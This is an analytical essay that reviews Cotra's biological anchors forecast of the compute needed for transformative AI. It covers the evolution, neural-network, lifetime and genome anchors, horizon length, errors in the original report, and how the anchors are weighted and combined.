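Sempere consulted Misha Yagudin, who said that omitting compute equal to 10% of what the model counts would be within its precision. Omitting an equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would be a mistake, and 1e10 times as much would be a disaster. "Concerning" and "a mistake" seem too harsh for a quantity this uncertain, because even a tenfold omission shifts the total by one order of magnitude, a fifth of the spread that Cotra gives the anchor.

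A reader commented that simulating the environment could take little enough compute to ignore. Using 4e24 FLOP/s for it would raise the second factor from 1e25 to 1.4e25, an increase of 0.15 OOM. Over the Earth's surface of 5e14 square metres, that is 8e9 FLOP/s per square metre, or 8e11 FLOP/s for each 10-by-10-metre square, which is more than Minecraft needs. The simulation could also use a smaller planet, or concentrate its computation where the animals are. Sempere answered that objects move between squares, so the boundaries would be awkward to handle, and that a world simulated only in places might not stay consistent.

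The same reader then worked out a much less favourable case. Shared among 1e21 worms, 4e24 FLOP/s leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. If each worm's surroundings instead needed a modest graphics card running at 1e11 FLOP/s, the environment would take 1e32 FLOP/s, and the total would rise by 7 OOM to 1e48. The reader thought worms mattered too little to justify this and preferred one card per human-sized animal, which would fit within the original budget.

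The gap between the two cases comes from whether the computation needed to simulate the environment depends on the area of the world or on the number of animals in it. The worm case looks excessive, since it gives each animal's surroundings ten million times as much computation as its nervous system performs. Most of the simulated detail could never affect what the worm does. But as Alexey Guzey remarked to Sempere, it is hard to know which details will make the neurons fire without computing the environment first.

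Shulman and Bostrom considered the problem in 2012 and were optimistic. They thought a test of an animal's competence might take far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime, and that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They conceded that a simulation accurate to the smallest particles would be infeasible. A blog post, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argues for simulating molecules and arrives at 1e60 FLOP. It multiplies 1e10 people by 1e28 atoms each, by 1e6 for other life and the environment, and by 1e16 seconds, with one FLOP per atom per second. That last figure is probably far too low, and the factor of 1e6 is arbitrary. The calculation also applies today's human population to all of evolutionary history, which Cotra avoided doing.

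Omitting a term that is probably negligible but could be huge, such as the compute for simulating the environment, may barely affect the median estimate of the total but make an upper bound far too low. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the case where every worm needs a graphics card to simulate its environment, and otherwise considers the environment negligible. The median stays at about 1e41 FLOP, but the mean rises to 1e47, and a budget with a 95% chance of being enough would have to be 1e48.

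### An estimate from sunlight

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify Sempere's objection. They calculated that running one computer of the kind used for Minecraft or for simulating the atmosphere throughout evolutionary history would add at most 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible. But that assumes a single machine for the entire planet, so it doesn't settle how much detail is needed. They spent about 15 hours looking for the smallest world that could produce intelligence, then gave up. They concluded that an estimate based on a smaller world would rest on guesses about what evolution might have required rather than on what it did require.

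They turned instead to a "thermodynamic" method that the researcher Ege Erdil had proposed, which limits evolution's computation by the energy available on Earth. Erdil starts from about 4e24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, applied at the 3 kelvin of outer space, that is enough to erase 1e47 bits. Erdil then subtracts

- 2 to 3 OOM because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- 4 to 5 OOM because physical systems work far above the Landauer minimum
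- 2 to 3 OOM because most of the energy does not go into evolution
- 2 OOM because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin.

The deductions add up to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. This matches the number in Astral Codex Ten's retelling, but it is not Cotra's estimate, and it covers more than brains.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer minimum with the efficiency of the human body or brain, assuming that people get at least as much computation from a joule as the average joule reaching the Earth produces.

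| Efficiency assumed | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 FLOP | 6e41 FLOP | 6e46 FLOP |
| Human body | 2e35 FLOP | 2e37 FLOP | 2e40 FLOP |
| Human brain | 2e36 FLOP | 9e37 FLOP | 6e40 FLOP |

They recommend about 2e40 FLOP as an improved upper bound, slightly below Cotra's central estimate. This result is hard to accept as a ceiling. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of Erdil's energy budget would give

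4e24 × 1e9 × 5e13 = 2e47 FLOP,

about three million times the 6e40 in the table. Their written explanation mentions sunlight that the Earth reflects or the atmosphere absorbs, but that accounts for only about half of the energy. The low ceiling therefore depends on further large deductions, and a deduction that is too big makes an upper bound invalid. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and describe the conversion from energy to FLOP as possibly "fundamentally flawed".

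The environment objection also applies to this method. A simulation can require far more computation than the process it copies, as brain emulation does, so the Earth's energy budget does not limit the computation a simulation of the Earth would need.

### Whether the sum gives an upper bound

Many people have used the anchor more as an upper limit on the compute transformative AI could need than as an estimate. Rerunning evolution is one way to get human-level intelligence, so if it would work, the way that needs the least compute needs no more than rerunning evolution does. Sempere found this argument the most persuasive part of the forecast, even though the anchor has a weight of only 10% in Cotra's final average.

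Progress in machine learning supports the idea that the limit is generous. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II, used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. If AI had to match evolution step for step, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. If evolution ran at 1e25 FLOP/s, GPT-6 Astra's much larger training run used about as much computation as 100 seconds of evolution. Natural selection was also a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point to the selection that went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and into repeatedly removing mutations that are always lethal. They say that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 OOM.

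This evidence makes the anchor more plausible as a ceiling and less plausible as an estimate. A reply in the online discussion *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* says the theory "completely fails to postdict the success of deep learning" and so deserves no further consideration. That is a good reason not to expect the requirement to be near 1e41, but it is not a reason to doubt that the requirement is lower.

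One argument against using 1e41 FLOP as a ceiling is that it is a central estimate, and a ceiling should come from the top of the range. If the estimate of nervous-system computation has a standard deviation of only 1 OOM, its 95th percentile is 4e42 FLOP. Combining Shulman and Bostrom's 1e25 neurons with the simple model of 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron gives 3e44 FLOP.

Another doubt comes from the selection effect that also complicates the Drake equation, which means that one success on Earth does not show that success was likely. Perhaps only one planet in a million with Earth's history ends up with intelligent life. Someone rerunning evolution would then need a million attempts on average, and the expected compute would be

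1e41 ÷ 1e-6 = 1e47 FLOP.

This correction multiplies the whole total, whereas the missing environment is one term in the sum. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the problem after arguing that an energy-based estimate otherwise looks safe. Erdil puts the correction at up to 6 OOM, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, but also gives a reason it may be zero. In the model Erdil uses, the last very unlikely step would typically have happened about 300 million years ago, whereas the abilities that distinguish general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, versions of the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

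Cotra's forecast leaves about a 10% chance that the compute requirement is larger than the anchor predicts, and Cotra considers 25% defensible but not 50%. The 10% assumes that researchers have the data and environments they need, so Sempere's objection adds to that risk. If a forecaster adds an independent 10% chance that the environment would take vastly more compute than the neurons, the chance that the requirement exceeds the anchor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

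How much a missing term matters depends on what else the forecaster believes. Suppose someone with no other information spreads the probability evenly in log space between 1e27 FLOP, roughly today's largest run, and the ceiling. The chance that less than 1e30 FLOP is enough is then 21% with a ceiling of 1e41, 14% with 1e48 and 9% with 1e60. Adding a missing term of 7 OOM, which raises the ceiling from 1e41 to 1e48, therefore removes a third of that probability. It changes almost nothing for someone who already expects, from evidence about existing models, that the requirement is far below 1e41. In the comments on Sempere's post, the reader who defended the anchor was surprised that anyone gave it much weight, and agreed that those who did should take the compute needed to simulate the environment more seriously.

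## The neural-network anchors and a factor that counts twice

The evolution anchor adds up computation that took place in nature. Cotra puts more weight on three neural-network anchors, which estimate what it would take to train a network of the usual 2020 design with roughly the brain's computing power. All three use the same product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. The model needs K × P^α data points, where P is its number of parameters and K and α are constants fitted to the training of existing models. In Cotra's worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. The units of F × H × K × P^α cancel to leave FLOP.

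A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model it is the time needed to process that many words. Epoch AI repeats Cotra's example of a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but also reads 1,000 times as fast. Its F, the FLOP it uses per subjective second, is the same as a human's, so F does not depend on how fast the model runs. Cotra's central value for F is 1e16, ten times the central estimate for the brain, to allow for 2020 designs being cruder than the brain's.

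### Deriving the parameters from F

Cotra gets P from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 such passes per second to be enough. Human speech runs at about 2.5 words a second, for example, and fast human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The middle of that range is 10, but a model with fewer parameters needs less training data, so researchers would try to raise the ratio. Cotra therefore sets P about 30 times (1.5 OOM) smaller than F. The central model has 3e14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

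Substituting P = F / 10^1.5 into the formula gives

training FLOP = H × K × 10^(−1.5α) × F^(1 + α).

When α is 0.8, the answer scales with F to the power 1.8, so an error of 1 OOM in F moves the answer by 1.8 OOM, or a factor of 63. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would produce a range of answers 7.2 OOM wide.

This is easy to miss when writing a simulation. Cotra describes the distribution of P as identical to that of F apart from the shift, so a programmer could draw from the two distributions separately. Large values of F would then often be paired with small values of P, and the errors would partly cancel, although the argument gives no reason for them to. The table shows the effect if F has a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, taking Cotra's allowance of about 3 OOM either way as two standard deviations. In the middle row, the ratio of F to P is a separate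 factor, and the two ranges behind it are treated as independent 90% ranges.

| Treatment of P | Spread from F and P together | Chance that they lower the answer at least 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| P is always F / 30 | 2.7 OOM | 13% |
| P is F divided by an uncertain ratio | 2.8 OOM | 14% |
| P is independent of F, with the same spread | 1.9 OOM | 6% |

Uncertainty about the ratio has little effect, but making P independent of F halves the chances of a very low requirement and of a very high one. One of Cotra's other anchors does this by setting P to the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. F therefore counts only once, and the anchor's distribution is narrower than those of the neural-network anchors.

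### The mouse-sized example

Cotra applies the formula to a problem that nobody had solved in 2020, training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People typically need several hours to learn such a game well, but Cotra assumes an effective horizon of one subjective hour, so H is 3,600 subjective seconds. The model should be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, which Cotra takes to mean at least 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. The report then prints

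3,600 × 1e11 × (1,700 × (1e11)^0.8) = 2e25 FLOP.

The left side actually comes to 3.9e26, because the expression has F in the place of P. Using the 3e9 parameters from the text gives

3,600 × 1e11 × (1,700 × (3e9)^0.8) ≈ 2e25 FLOP.

The 1.5 OOM shift, raised to the power 0.8, gives a factor of 16, so Cotra's result is right and the printed formula is wrong. At Cotra's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the correct amount of compute costs about $200 million, and the amount given by the printed formula costs about $4 billion. Cotra used the cost to explain why nobody had trained such a model, and that explanation works with either figure. When publishing *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that it might contain errors and that the estimates were "very much in flux".

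### Changing one scaling constant at a time

The value of 0.8 for α came largely from a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues. Cotra noted in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that newer research, known as the Chinchilla result, found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. That makes α equal to 1, so F counts fully twice and an error of 1 OOM in F becomes 2 OOM.

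K has to change along with α, because both come from one line fitted to the same models. Raising α to 1 and leaving K at 1,700 would multiply the data for the central model by about 800. A commenter on Cotra's update puts the Chinchilla ratio at about 30 tokens per parameter. At that ratio the central model needs about 1e16 tokens, only 14 times the 6.8e14 data points from the old constants. The errors in K and α are negatively correlated, so a forecaster who varies them independently overstates the uncertainty, whereas the mistake with F and P understates it.

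Another commenter thinks the Chinchilla result also undermines F. An animal can't easily double its training data, since that would take a longer life or faster senses. Evolution may therefore have produced larger brains than it would have with unlimited data, and a much smaller network could match them by training on more. Someone replies that a larger model learns faster from the same new data, which is what matters for general intelligence. If this commenter is right and F should be ten times lower, the requirement falls 63-fold, though training on the extra data would offset part of that reduction.

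### Effective horizon length and the three anchors

H, the horizon, is the amount of data a model must process, on average, to tell whether a small change to it improved its performance. Cotra calls it the biggest source of uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's list of what makes H vary, which includes how rare and noisy the feedback is, how long an action's consequences take to play out, and whether rare situations matter a lot. The horizon is long for running a company and very short for predicting the next word, where the right answer arrives immediately.

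Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly current methods learn. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few years. An AI that transforms the economy would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and researchers seem unlikely to write such a learning method by hand. They could instead use meta-learning, which means training a model until it develops its own method. Evolution did something similar with animals over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take that much subjective time to tell which of two models learns better.

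On the other hand, much valuable work consists of short, repetitive pieces, such as customer service calls. Human feedback can also reward a step whose benefit comes much later, as when parents praise a child for doing homework. Cotra considers everything from one second to several years plausible, and splits the range into three log-uniform bands, one for each anchor. The table shows the product of the central values (F = 1e16, P = 3e14, K = 1,700, α = 0.8 and the median of H) beside the published medians.

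| Anchor | Range of H in subjective seconds | Median H | Product of central values | Cotra's median | Median in Epoch AI's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1e3 | 32 seconds | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 1e3 to 1e6 | 8.8 hours | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 | 1 year | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP | 1e37 FLOP |

Cotra's text mistakenly gives the lower end of the long band as 8.8 hours. A band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months instead of a year.

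The medians don't fit the formula exactly. The anchors differ only in H, and their bands are copies of one another shifted by 3 OOM, so the medians should also be 3 OOM apart. Cotra's are 3.5 OOM apart and Epoch AI's are 2.5. Medians of 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 would have the expected spacing and fall halfway between the two sets in log space, so coarse rounding in both documents could explain the mismatch.

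Even then, the products would be about seven times too high. Cotra gives the medians without a derivation, and the gap remains unexplained. The most likely source is the number of data points. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update quotes the report's median as 22 trillion data points, while the central values give 680 trillion. The genome anchor has a similar gap, with a product of 4e34 FLOP and a published median of 3e33. K and α had their own probability distributions, and a median K of 170 instead of 1,700 would bring the genome and medium-horizon anchors within a factor of two of their published medians. An error of 0.8 OOM is small next to the 2.7 OOM spread from F and P alone.

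The doubled factor also makes F rival H as the main source of uncertainty. A log-uniform distribution over all nine orders of magnitude of H has a spread of 2.6 OOM, about the same as F and P contribute together. Treating F and P as independent would make H appear to contribute almost twice as much variance as the two combined.

### The sum inside H

The formula looks like a pure product, but H is an average over everything a model learns. If training uses n₁ data points with horizon h₁, n₂ with horizon h₂ and so on, then

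H = (n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

The numerator is a sum, and a tiny share of the data can contribute most of it. Suppose 99% of the data points have a horizon of one second and 1% have a horizon of 1e8 seconds, about three years. H is then about a million seconds. The geometric mean of the same horizons is 1.2 seconds, so averaging them in log space would make the compute estimate too low by a factor of nearly a million.

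Cotra reports that some researchers think predicting text or video teaches a model nearly everything it needs, so it can pick up longer skills from a negligible amount of extra data and H stays short. Others expect that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must consist of long tasks, which then make up most of the sum, as in the example above. Cotra first leaned towards the second view but ended up very uncertain.

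The third opinion is that the need for data shrinks steadily as tasks get longer, because short skills partly transfer to longer ones. Cotra models it with ten timescales: 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to 1e9 seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction q of what remains goes to the next, and whatever is left at the end goes to the longest. This gives

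H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹.

For q = 0.2, the bracketed part contributes 3.8 million seconds and the last term 134 million, for a total of 4.4 years. For q = 0.8, they contribute 409 and 512 seconds, for a total of 15 minutes.

| Fraction of remaining data used at each step | Share of data at the longest timescale | H | Share of H from the longest timescale |
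|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 25 days | 89% |
| 80% | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 90% | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 11% |

Each step makes tasks ten times longer and multiplies the remaining data by 1 − q, so each term is 10(1 − q) times the one before. The terms therefore grow whenever q is below 90%. Nobody knows q even roughly, and moving it from 20% to 80% changes the compute requirement by 5.2 OOM. Nearly all of that change comes from how much data the longest tasks need, and no evidence in the model supports that amount.

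Learning a long task may take fewer long examples than its length suggests. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's bot learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* (2023), which discusses reinforcement learning experiments, reports that the number of samples a model needed in a toy problem was the sum of a part fixed by the task and a part proportional to the horizon. If the two parts were equal at a horizon of 100 steps, going from 1 step to 100 would only about double the samples. Long tasks would then need less compute than the formula implies, although the toy problem left out the rare feedback that often comes with them. The experiments also supported the form of the formula, because compute still followed a power law in model size, with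 an exponent similar to that for language models.

### What language models since 2020 suggest

DeepSeek V3's published figures allow a rough estimate of the H in use today. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and three or four words are about five tokens, so F is 2 × 37 billion × 5 = 3.7e11 FLOP per subjective second. With Cotra's constants, K × P^α is 4.8e11 data points. Training took 3.3e24 FLOP, so

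H = 3.3e24 / (3.7e11 × 4.8e11) ≈ 18 subjective seconds.

Counting all 671 billion parameters in P would lower this to about 2 seconds. Both figures are in the short band, and part of each comes from developers using more data per parameter since Chinchilla.

Reinforcement learning on longer tasks has since taken a growing share of training, perhaps as much as half of the chip time for Grok 4. Even an equal split would make total compute only twice that of pretraining, raising the average H by 0.3 OOM. This calculation is useful because it replaces a vague question about long tasks with one about compute budgets.

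Models trained this way can now do long tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time human experts need. In February 2026 the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post by Cotra, who now works at METR. Cotra expected the figure to pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

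METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's H. The time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace (METR, 2026), while H measures how much experience training needs for each data point. Astral Codex Ten argues that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because models already handle tasks that take people hours. But if models trained mostly on short-horizon data can do such tasks, that suggests skills learned on short tasks transfer to longer work, which is evidence for a short H. The short-horizon anchor would fail if models trained on far more than 1e31 FLOP still fell short of transformative AI, and GPT-6 Astra used about a ten-thousandth of that.

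Cotra's post gives another reason training may not need very long horizons. A programmer can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a year-long project nearly always divides into smaller pieces. If agents can reliably do tasks of 80 hours or so, teams of them might handle much larger projects, though Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. H is also shorter when checking the result is easy and takes few resources. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AIs will complete half of some software tasks that would take people years or decades, provided that the results are this easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about work whose results take years to judge.

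The evidence for long horizons is mostly about learning new skills. AI Futures Project describes Claude playing Pokémon and wandering for hours through levels that a person would finish in minutes. It argues that developers can't fix this with practice alone, since a billion games at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. That is 3.6e13 subjective seconds, about 12 times as much as DeepSeek V3's training text, so compute alone would not rule it out if a second of play took no more compute than a second of reading. A shortage of suitable games is a stronger obstacle. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, matches Cotra's figure for a model that learns new games as fast as a person. But OpenAI used that compute mainly to train GPT-4 to predict text, so GPT-4 was not a test of Cotra's figure.

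## Combining six biological anchors into one distribution

Cotra's forecast uses six anchors, three based on neural networks and one each on evolution, a human lifetime, and the human genome. Their medians run from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP, and Cotra mixes them into one distribution. A mixture is right for this question because of how Cotra defines the weights. Someone who read the anchors as six separate ways to build the same system would take their minimum and get an answer almost 7 OOM lower.

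### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor treats a person's development as a training run. Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, to reach peak productivity. Over that time the brain performs

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP.

This was only about ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar in 2019, and DeepSeek V3's training run later used three times this amount.

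Cotra raises the figure by 3 OOM, to a median of 1e27, and calls the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary. She raises it mainly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played for about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for about 10,000. Human-made devices also trail their natural counterparts by more in manufacturing cost (3 to 5 OOM) than in operating energy (1 to 3 OOM), and training is more like manufacturing. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. The resulting distribution has a spread of about 5 OOM, with a longer tail on the high side.

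Cotra considers this anchor unlikely to be right. It would require either a model far smaller than the brain that could learn from feedback every few seconds, or a large model that learned far more from each data point than any existing model does. It would also mean that well-funded companies could already have trained transformative AI for $30 million to $1 billion and had not realized it.

### The genome anchor

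Evolution did not search through all possible large brains. It searched through genomes, which are small and contain instructions for growing a brain. The genome anchor therefore uses the neural-network formula, F × H × K × P^α, but sets the number of parameters P to the 7.5e8 bytes of information in the human genome. The horizon H is log-uniform between 1 and 32 subjective years, with a median of about 1.7e8 seconds. With the same central constants as before, this gives

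1e16 × 1.7e8 × 1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8 ≈ 4e34 FLOP,

about ten times Cotra's published median of 3e33. The neural-network anchors have a similar gap.

Taken literally, the genome anchor requires researchers to design a network that performs about 13 million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, compared with about 30 for the central neural-network model. Cotra doubts that anyone could do this quickly, because it would probably require understanding how genes build a brain. As a test, Cotra applied the anchor to a mouse-sized model that learns a new video game in an hour. A mouse has as much DNA as a person, so the run would take 1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP and cost under $3 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which is evidence against the anchor.

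Cotra finds a looser reading of the genome anchor more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary large network and the genome indicates how much of its training data must consist of long tasks. The formula gives 2.1e10 long data points, about one in 30,000 of the 6.8e14 that the central neural network needs. The long data points would still account for nearly all of the compute, since each takes years of subjective time.

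Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and objected that genome size is a poor guide to ability. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and much of the human genome concerns organs other than the brain.

### The weights

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28, after the cut-off described below | 5% | 5% |
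| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | Higher than all of them | 10% | 100% |

Each weight is the probability that the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods follows that anchor's distribution. Cotra set several of the weights by working down from the top. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor "or something cheaper" would work, and an 80% chance of the same for the long-horizon anchor, which she calls a "naive default". She gave the three lowest anchors 35% between them, and the rest follows by subtraction.

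Some summaries have the weights wrong. Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of the original. Alexander lists them correctly. Swapping the two weights raises the mixture's median by a factor of about three.

Nobody has a compute figure for the 10% assigned to "none of these." Cotra plots an arbitrary curve for it and says the curve's location is irrelevant. That is legitimate for a median, which depends only on how much probability lies above and below it. Calculating a mean would require a compute figure for that 10%.

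### Cutting off the compute already tried

The largest known training run of 2019 was AlphaStar's, at about 1e23 FLOP, and it cost about $1 million. Cotra argued that if a run of that size or slightly larger were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have trained it, or at least have had a huge economic impact on the way. So Cotra multiplied each anchor's distribution by a factor that depends on x, the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP required:

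- 0 if x is below 23
- (x − 23) / 4 if x is between 23 and 27
- 1 if x is above 27.

A requirement of 1e25 FLOP, for example, keeps half its probability. Each distribution is then rescaled to total 1. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, which moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5%.

Scaling back up hides part of the update. An account that gave a 30% chance to something that didn't happen has become less credible, so its weight in the mixture should fall as well:

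new weight ∝ old weight × share of probability kept.

An initial weight of 7% for the lifetime anchor would become about 5%. Cotra made this correction by judgement rather than by formula when choosing the weights.

A simple model reproduces these losses fairly well. If each anchor is a lognormal with a spread of 4 OOM, centred on its median before the cut-off, the lifetime anchor loses 32% and the short-horizon anchor 7%. The rest of this section uses this model. The results are approximate because Cotra's own curves are skewed and differ in width.

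Developers have since trained models with about 10,000 times AlphaStar's compute, so a forecaster could repeat the update with both ends of the cut-off raised by 4 OOM. The lifetime anchor's weight would fall from 5% to 2.6%, and the short-horizon anchor's from 20% to 17%. Improved algorithms are a reason to raise the cut-off further, because a FLOP now achieves more than it did in 2020. But the original argument relied partly on AI not yet having a large economic effect, and that part has weakened, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. One would expect large revenues shortly before transformative AI as well as long before it.

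### Mean, mixture or minimum

The table compares four ways of combining the anchors. The weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, on the assumption that one of the six is right.

| Method | Result | Chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the medians | 1e40 FLOP | none |
| Average in log space (logarithmic pool) | 3.5e34 FLOP | 13% |
| Mixture | Median of 3e34 FLOP | 18% |
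| Smallest of six independent draws | Median of 5e27 FLOP | 85% |

The arithmetic mean of the anchors' medians, 1e40 FLOP, is useless here because the evolution anchor supplies 99.8% of it. Dropping that anchor lowers the mean to 2e37 FLOP. The 1e40 figure also understates the expected requirement, because it averages medians rather than means. If each anchor had a spread of 4 orders of magnitude, the mean requirement would be about 3e58 FLOP, almost entirely from outcomes that are very unlikely under the model.

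The log-space average and the mixture's median are nearly equal because the weights are roughly balanced around the medium-horizon anchor. However, the mixture has a spread of about 5 orders of magnitude, compared with 4 for the logarithmic pool, because it includes the possibility that one of the extreme anchors is right.

Taking the minimum of the six anchors gives an estimate nearly 7 orders of magnitude below the mixture's, only about five times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run. One argument for using the minimum is economic. Yudkowsky (2021) writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that researchers behave like shoppers, who buy "where goods are cheapest and delivered earliest".

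Three of the six anchors describe the same method, training a large neural network, and differ only in H, the amount of experience needed per data point. If learning to do long tasks takes a year of experience per data point, a run that allows 30 seconds will fail, so a developer can't choose the smaller value to save compute. The three values of H are competing guesses about one unknown, and taking the minimum of the resulting compute estimates assumes that the lowest guess is correct.

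The weights already allow for developers choosing the cheapest method. Suppose the anchors are routes in order of compute, and let p be the chance that a route works if every cheaper one has failed. Then

weight of a route = p × the chance that every cheaper route fails.

For the short horizon, 20% = p × 95%, so p is 21%. The same calculation gives 5% for the lifetime anchor, 13% for the genome, 46% for the medium horizon, 43% for the long horizon and 50% for evolution. The mixture is therefore a minimum over routes that may not work. The plain minimum in the table is the special case in which every route is certain to work (p = 100%).

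Anyone who uses the plain minimum must be sure that a model could learn what it needs from about a thousand lifetimes' worth of brain computation, give or take a few orders of magnitude, and that each of the other routes would work if tried. The minimum depends mostly on the lifetime anchor. Removing that anchor raises the minimum's median a hundredfold, to 5e29 FLOP, but only doubles the mixture's median. Whether the anchors' errors are independent matters less. If all six estimates were wrong by the same factor, the lifetime anchor would always be the smallest, so the minimum would have that anchor's median.

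Moderate optimism about the lifetime anchor has a moderate effect. Raising its p from 5% to 20%, and leaving the others as they are, lowers the median of the full mixture from 2e35 to 1e34 FLOP. (The full mixture, including the 10% for "none of these", has a higher median than the 3e34 in the table.)

### How much the weights matter

Changing the weights often has little effect. Alexander, who liked the lifetime anchor more than Cotra did and the genome anchor less, tried giving 20% each to the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors and nothing to the genome anchor. These weights, together with changes to four assumptions about spending, economic growth and technical progress, moved the forecast's median by only 13 years. In Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, Alexander reported that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same result because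 the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

The simplified model supports this for the median but not for the tails.

| Weights | Median | Chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough | Chance that more than 1e40 is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2e35 | 16% | 24% |
| Short and long horizons swapped | 5e35 | 15% | 25% |
| Alexander's | 3e34 | 23% | 20% |
| Medium horizon only | 3e34 | 12% | 8% |
| Lifetime raised to 20% | 1e34 | 24% | 20% |
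| A one-third chance that the long horizon or something cheaper works | 4e39 | 7% | 47% |

The first four medians differ by a factor of about 15 at most, a small gap for a quantity this uncertain. They are close because Cotra puts 35% of the weight below the medium-horizon anchor and 35% above it (including "none of these"), so the median falls in that anchor's range. Removing equal weights from both sides cannot move it far. Using the medium-horizon anchor alone lowers the requirement about fivefold from Cotra's median, equivalent to one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate.

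The last row comes from Cotra's remark that someone could reasonably assign a probability of about a third, instead of 80%, to the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute being enough. If the other five anchors keep their proportions and the evolution anchor gets the weight they lose, the median rises by more than 4 OOM. As an opinion, this change is no more extreme than the others, but it moves weight from one side of the median to the other, and the 50% point falls within a different anchor.

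A mixture's median is also very sensitive to the weights when it falls in a gap between components. In the first section's example of two accounts at 1e24 and 1e30 FLOP, each with a spread of 1 OOM, raising the low account's weight from 50% to 60% lowers the median from 1e27 to 1e25. Cotra's anchors are wide enough to overlap and leave no such gap. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the evolution anchor to the lifetime anchor lowers the mixture's median only about 20-fold, even though the two anchors' medians are 13 OOM apart.

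For anyone concerned with early arrival, the column for 1e30 FLOP matters more than the median. The probabilities in that column differ by a factor of two between using the medium-horizon anchor alone and giving the lifetime anchor a 20% weight, a difference that checking only the median would miss.

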